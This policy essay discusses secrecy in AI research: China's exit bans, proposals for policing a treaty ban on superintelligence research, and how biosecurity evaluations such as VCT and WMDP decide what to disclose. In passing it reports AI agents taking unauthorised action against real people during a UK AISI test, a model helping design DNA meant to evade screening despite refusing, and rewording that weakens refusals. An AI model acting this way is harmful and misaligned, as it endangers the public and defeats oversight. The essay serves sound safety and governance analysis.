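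A new regulation on entering and leaving the country, in force since 15 September, gives officials a more formal power to impose exit bans. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), translated into English by Sinocism, lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Exit bans for the other offences in the article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

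*841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (宋 and 管, 2026), points out that the regulation creates no general duty to seek approval before leaving. The approvals that Bloomberg described presumably rest on other rules or on unpublished instructions. Separate rules on foreign investment took effect in July. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* explains that sending technical staff abroad, or arranging cross-border training for them, can now count as exporting technology.

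One case seems to have particularly alarmed officials. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, cites reports that in March China barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the $2 billion deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

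These travel limits cover know-how that American export controls miss, including what an engineer remembers about failed experiments. They fit oddly with DeepSeek's habit of publishing its methods in detail. Chinese officials may think the unpublished part matters more, or they may be afraid of losing the people. The limits do not stop researchers from sharing what they know on video calls. According to the InternetUA summary, ambitious researchers may also now leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

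The rules could also catch people who pose no risk. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences are vague and easy to adjust. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should keep researchers through better funding and a sense of public purpose instead of copying China. For the United States, this advice is practical as well as principled, because so many of its AI researchers come from abroad that threatening to stop them leaving would discourage others from coming.

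### Review before publication

Scher, who works at MIRI, examines how governments could police a ban on some kinds of AI research. The aim is to keep anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe, rather than to protect an American lead. Scher lists 28 possible checks but leaves open exactly which research to forbid.

One check is pre-publication review. Organisations and researchers whose permitted work is close to banned research would send their results to a verification body, perhaps with staff from several of the countries in the agreement. Reviewers, possibly helped by automated classifiers, would decide whether a paper contained banned research. Scher would also have researchers register their plans in advance, so that they could find out a project was banned before spending a year on it.

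Reviewers would see only what people sent them. To find the rest, inspectors could search public papers and code, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does with scientific literature on nuclear technology. They could also interview researchers and pay whistleblowers. But computer scientists often develop their code in public, so a method may be available to everyone before there is a manuscript to review. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers had the same weakness.

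A single government could use this kind of review to keep methods from its rivals, though Scher does not propose that. The review would mainly affect universities and the few companies that still publish, because labs that do not plan to publish their recipes would have nothing to submit.

### Research bans under a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal for a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. The treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce, such as methods for training a model across many small, scattered sites.

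It would also require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's largest V4 model took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly ten times the upper limit. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

To catch breaches, Scher suggests stationing auditors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants, and having AI systems screen the companies' code. Inspectors could also read the code for large training runs and look for methods that nobody knew before the ban. This check is clever because a secret method is most useful on large clusters, which are also the easiest to find and watch. An unexplained jump in a model's test results would be another warning.

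Small experiments are a much bigger problem. Scher cites a study that found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. Both figures are below the treaty's limits, so a group could have developed these innovations without registering its chips or asking permission for a training run. It would still have broken the research ban, but inspectors would have had to learn of the work from a person rather than from the hardware.

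Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI makes it harder. As long as research needs rare human experts, of whom there may be tens of thousands, inspectors can interview them. If AI agents can do the research, a hidden cluster may be enough to continue it. Scher still expects a criminal ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Many people would stop because the work was illegal and hard to fund.

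If research continued secretly, the treaty's limits would also become outdated, like the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would then have to monitor more and more computing power.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the end of America's lead and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information. The risk of leaks would bother security officials most, because a treaty meant to stop dangerous research would have to let foreign inspectors near the recipes those officials want to hide.

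### The Corson conditions in two cases

The Corson panel's four conditions for restricting university research are older and more modest than either proposal. They clearly separate two cases when applied to AI, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

The first example is a university group that invents an optimiser as good as Muon. Like most work on frontier AI, the optimiser meets the conditions on speed and use. But it would be hard to show that it gives a significant near-term military advantage. Halving the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months of normal progress if methods improve 3× a year, and four months if they improve 10×. Both sides would benefit, and no weapon depends on it. The optimiser also fails the condition on sources, because Moonshot's work on Muon shows that Chinese researchers can make the same kind of advance. The panel would have left this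 research alone.

A frontier lab's full reinforcement-learning recipe does much better. It includes the training problems, the grading programs, the settings and the record of what failed. It also meets the conditions on speed and use more easily than the optimiser does, because the same training can make a model better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that the advantage could be large for a rival with a good base model and enough chips. The condition on sources is more doubtful, because a few American companies may be the only ones with the newest version, but perhaps only for months.

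So the recipe probably qualifies, at least for a while. But the panel's remedies would hardly help, because they were terms in government research agreements, and the lab has no such agreement and does not intend to publish. It needs protection against thieves and departing employees. The remedies could apply to university researchers, but the case for restricting their work is weaker.

### Objections to more secrecy

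Safety researchers object that they can't work out why a model behaves badly without knowing how its developer trained it. One answer is for labs to publish measurements without the methods behind them. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss to help labs agree on safety limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this tells competitors more about where OpenAI stands, though he thought the release was worth it. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that labs rarely share such data.

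This answer covers only the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so it would not show o3's gain over GPT-4o. Lorica also relays Anthropic's warning that limits on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The objection is therefore strongest for the part of the recipe that labs guard most closely. Giving vetted outside researchers confidential access would partly address the objection, but other scientists could not check their work.

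Another objection is that secrecy harms universities. Chandar and Frazier worry that as professors and students leave for the labs, society will lose the independent experts it needs to govern AI. Students have one more reason to leave if they can learn the best methods only inside a company. Defenders of secrecy can correctly reply that universities still have detailed Chinese reports to teach from, and that many useful innovations need only a few chips. But a university can seldom afford to test whether its idea works at scale, and it is risky for American teaching to depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish.

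Secrecy may also concentrate power in the few firms that hold the best methods. AI agents widen the gap between these firms and everyone else. Chandar and Frazier report that agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. The main argument against sharing the methods is that it also spreads the danger. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. If training keeps getting cheaper and anyone can copy the methods, then soon after a frontier model can help novices make biological weapons, novices will be able to afford to train a model like it.

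That reply is persuasive for a few abilities, but it doesn't justify secrecy for every optimiser. Openness alone would do little to disperse power, because the leading firms would still own most of the chips. Legal restrictions could concentrate power further, since the officials enforcing them would gain power too. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. At present, no company can keep a recipe to itself for long, because employees change jobs and rivals rediscover methods. A strict research ban would weaken both of these checks.

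## Evaluations and safety findings

Labs that keep their training recipes secret still publish long accounts of how they tested their models. Some of the material behind those accounts could help someone make a weapon, but the rest provides most of the evidence outsiders have about whether a model is safe. It therefore matters a good deal which parts a lab or government withholds.

### The parts of an evaluation

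| Part | Who gains from publication | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Researchers who want to repeat the test or find errors in it | People who want the answers, and developers who train on them |
| Methods for drawing out a dangerous ability | Other testers, who might otherwise underestimate a model | People trying to get past a model's safeguards |
| Scores | Officials, customers and other developers | Someone choosing a model for an attack |
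| The safety lesson | Developers whose models have the same fault | Someone who exploits the fault before developers fix it |

A tester who only asks a model for help with a dangerous task may get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the model can't do it. So testers switch off filters, supply specialist software, rephrase requests or retrain the model. An accurate account of what worked is useful both to later testers and to anyone who wants the model's help with the dangerous task.

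Publishing scores usually carries the least risk. The American company Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 with its first open-weight model. The report ranks 13 open models on their practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens. An attacker could use the ranking to pick a model, but the choice would hardly matter because all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts.

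### Hazardous questions and spoiled ones

Test writers withhold questions for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Some questions, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, may be hazardous because a reader could use the answer. Others, such as a question about a failed experiment, may be harmless to read but useless as tests once a model has trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination.

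SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps a "holdout" set of questions that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the holdout set, it was probably trained on the shared ones. SecureBio also puts canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked copies easy to find, in its files. It gives developers only overall scores so that they can't target particular questions.

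Those measures protect the test, but a canary string does not stop a person from reading a dangerous answer. SecureBio redacts or withholds hazardous text after checking it against a list of topics that models should refuse or consulting outside experts. A test writer can replace a contaminated test and publish the old one, but dangerous instructions may stay dangerous for decades. Anyone who withholds questions should therefore explain whether they are protecting the test or keeping dangerous information from readers, because only the second reason justifies secrecy after the test has been retired.

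### A test with private questions

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments on viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

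"Virology Capabilities Test" doesn't publish its questions, though some developers can run the test. A large part of the reason is probably to keep the questions out of training data, since the techniques they cover are ones virologists use every day. But the full answer key would also collect a lot of practical knowledge that is hard to find anywhere else.

In the multiple-choice form, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

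Reflection AI's open-weight Beam model also scored 52%, but on a later version of the test and only on the 107 questions without images, so the two results aren't comparable. Reflection AI published its scoring formula, the number of runs and the length limit for each answer, which lets readers judge how carefully it ran the test, but it did not publish the questions.

A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. NTI (2026), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, cautions that knowledge scores may provide little evidence of added risk if a lack of materials, hands-on skill or laboratory space is holding an attacker back. It would put more weight on evidence that a model can fix failures or operate scientific tools. The details of tests for those abilities are also the most useful to an attacker.

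SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 includes tests of that kind. In one task, a model tries to design pieces of viral DNA that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts, but it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. When SecureBio quotes a refusal from another task, it replaces the dangerous goal and the correct answers with bracketed descriptions. Any developer can learn from the report that counting refusals overstates how safe a model is, without learning what the model was asked to design.

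### A test built from safer questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and published its questions. The multiple-choice questions in WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. There were 4,157 at first and 3,668 in later descriptions, and they cost more than $200,000 to write. They test knowledge that is a precursor to, close to or a component of something truly dangerous. Two additional experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the full set against the EAR and the ITAR.

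The experts removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these private and tested two models on them and on the public questions. The models scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the public questions were a fair substitute for the private ones, at least for models of that period.

WMDP was also meant to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models, which is called unlearning. Li and colleagues' method cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Since each question has four options, guessing alone gives 25%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows is:

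(score − 25%) ÷ 75%

By that measure, the model's score fell from 54% to about 6%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost much of its ordinary virology knowledge. Other researchers could repeat and improve on this work because the questions were public. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used them in November.

The public questions were less useful for measuring risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Ho and Berg (2025) judged WMDP largely saturated because the leading models scored too close to the maximum to distinguish them with the test. They also thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz. Evaluators can no longer learn much from a high WMDP score, though a low one is still reassuring.

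### When the law makes a test secret

Despite its name, WMDP has no section on nuclear weapons, where the law is much stricter. The US government treats data on weapon design as "born secret", so a question about warheads with a correct answer attached could be secret from the moment someone writes it. An answer key written by people with clearances would be worse than one written by amateurs, because it would confirm which of the many public claims about bomb design are true.

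In practice, companies leave testing for nuclear risks to the government. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, evaluates the company's models for these risks. The agency shares only high-level measurements and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish any of the results, including scores.

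Biology has no such rule, so officials can classify a test they write from secret information, but they normally can't classify one that a university or company writes from open sources with its own money.

Export control is the more likely problem. The Commerce Control List includes many dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and entry 1E001 covers the technology for developing or producing them. Exporters need a licence to send that technology almost anywhere. The ITAR covers agents modified to make them better weapons. General advice on growing cells would rarely be controlled, since it applies to thousands of harmless experiments, but detailed instructions for producing one listed virus might be. A score contains no technology, so publishing one should not need a licence.

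The EAR puts cautious test writers at a disadvantage. It does not cover questions that anyone can download, but it does cover questions kept private because they are dangerous, so a foreign doctoral student on the team might need a licence to read the most hazardous ones. SecureBio takes legal advice on export control and, according to its *2025 in Review*, has briefed an advisory committee to BIS, but few university groups have that kind of legal help.

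### A disclosure ladder

The law therefore leaves most decisions about biological tests to the people who write them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for such decisions. Suppose a university group writes 300 questions on producing dangerous viruses and finds that an open-weight model outscores experts on them. The group also finds that one way of rewording a request gets past the model's refusals.

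| Level | Navaie's definition | What the group might release |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, test method and overall results | The scores, the experts' scores, the scoring rule and how the group wrote the questions |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, and with the reason logged | Sample questions and transcripts, with the viruses and techniques blanked out |
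| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders | The questions and answers, for a second team that will repeat the test |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material now, the material itself once risks fall | The exact rewording, once it no longer works on models in use |

One evaluation can thus use all four levels. The scheme is weakest in the last row. The developer of a hosted model could block the rewording within days, but users of an open-weight model can keep running the old version indefinitely, so the date for L3 might never come. The scheme also has no level for material that nobody else should see. If ten of the 300 questions amounted to a working protocol, the group should probably destroy them or give them to a government laboratory instead of planning a release.

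Navaie is more useful on who should decide. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and, normally, an outside expert in the field. They would have to write down:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how likely that is and how much harm it could do
- whether redaction or controlled access would be enough
- which level they have chosen
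- when they will look at the decision again

The committee members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could appeal to a new committee in which at least half the members had no part in the original decision. This would be a lot of work for a student's thesis. But a group that can't fill in the first line, on who would misuse the material and how, may not have a good reason to withhold it.

### Why safety findings should be the last thing restricted

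When a lab keeps a safety finding secret, outsiders can't tell whether its claims are true, whereas secrecy about a training recipe leaves them with a worse model. Navaie checked ten papers on AI safety and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone, but citing one is evidently not routine.

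Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had disclosed about biological risk by June 2025. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) appeared to have published nothing. Anthropic disclosed the most, but its account of one trial was still unclear. The trial measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and the model's system card didn't give the range of possible scores.

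Publishing the range of a score can't help anyone make a weapon. Ho and Berg concluded that the danger of publishing such details was unlikely to explain every omission. They pointed out that labs have a reason to test or report too little, because a bad result means more restrictions on their product. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards.

More recent disclosures show that outsiders can scrutinize a safety judgment with even a little information. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same judgment on Mythos 5.1, and an outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed it. *Review of the CB risk determination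 in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that, as far as the group knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for this threshold in May. This matters to anyone relying on the judgment, and the group could find it out only because Anthropic describes its tests in each card.

Governments have also become more open. The UK's AI Security Institute mostly kept its results within government and the companies until it published a general report in December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarizes one of the report's findings, that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. This finding gives ministers a reason to act while giving attackers almost no usable information.

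UK AISI has also published embarrassing findings about its own work. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Other testers needed to know quickly because they also give models internet access and switch off some safety filters.

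### Findings that also help attackers

Some safety findings are hard to separate from instructions for getting around safeguards. SecureBio reported that presenting a request as harmless could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training works well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training may undo it. This shows developers that they shouldn't rely on the safeguard alone, but it could also lead attackers to try further training. A finding can also help a rival build a stronger model, for example if testers discover that a certain set of tools doubles a model's success at research tasks.

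The objection holds for working prompts, tool set-ups and transcripts of successful attacks. It is a much weaker reason to hide the general result, because people who break safeguards already know that rewording and retraining are worth trying, while a hospital or ministry choosing a model may not. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test for publication, the warning helps defenders more. For a hosted model, a short delay while the developer makes repairs removes most of the remaining risk. When nobody can repair the fault, as with weights that are already public, the tester can still publish the warning and leave out the method.

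### Vetted access for academics

One compromise is to share sensitive material only with vetted researchers. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University argued that legitimate researchers should have access to biological data, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

Access checks can be light. WMDP's questions are public, but the collection of biology papers used for unlearning is available only through SecureBio's request form. Applicants list their affiliations and every collaborator who might see the files, and agree not to pass them on. SecureBio invites applicants to write if nothing arrives within 24 hours, so it can't be investigating them very deeply. That seems reasonable for a collection of scientific papers, but it would not be enough for a model without safeguards.

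Programmes that limit access to vetted researchers have a mixed record. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

A safer arrangement keeps the material on the owner's computers and lets researchers work on it there. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, does this, and its data have supported thousands of studies. But in April 2026, copies of participants' data, without their names, appeared for sale on a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced one of three incidents to an approved project at Tongji Hospital, where an unvetted temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account to export the data. According to Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026), UK Biobank and Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, worked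 with the British and Chinese governments to remove the listings before anyone bought the data. UK Biobank then temporarily suspended access, monitored exports more closely and banned the institutions involved. Its experience suggests that restricting data exports is at least as important as checking who has access.

Access can also be too limited to answer a researcher's question. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week. OpenAI had turned off the filters around the model, but the model was still trained to refuse, and on several tasks it refused so often that SecureBio couldn't tell how capable it was. Researchers also depend on the company to give them the right material. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given academics studying its effects on politics left out about half of its American users.

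Confidentiality also burdens researchers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and runs background checks on the people it hires. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes one-to-one training in which new staff practise answering awkward questions. METR restricts information about sensitive projects to the people working on them, even inside the organisation. A professor whose students present unfinished work at a weekly meeting would find such restrictions difficult, and a student who spends three years on material she can't discuss may struggle to write a thesis.

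The contract matters most to a university. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal from its reports, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. A university could accept the same terms and probably keep the fundamental research exclusion. If a company could veto the findings, the lab would lose the exclusion, and readers would have no way to know what it had been told not to publish.
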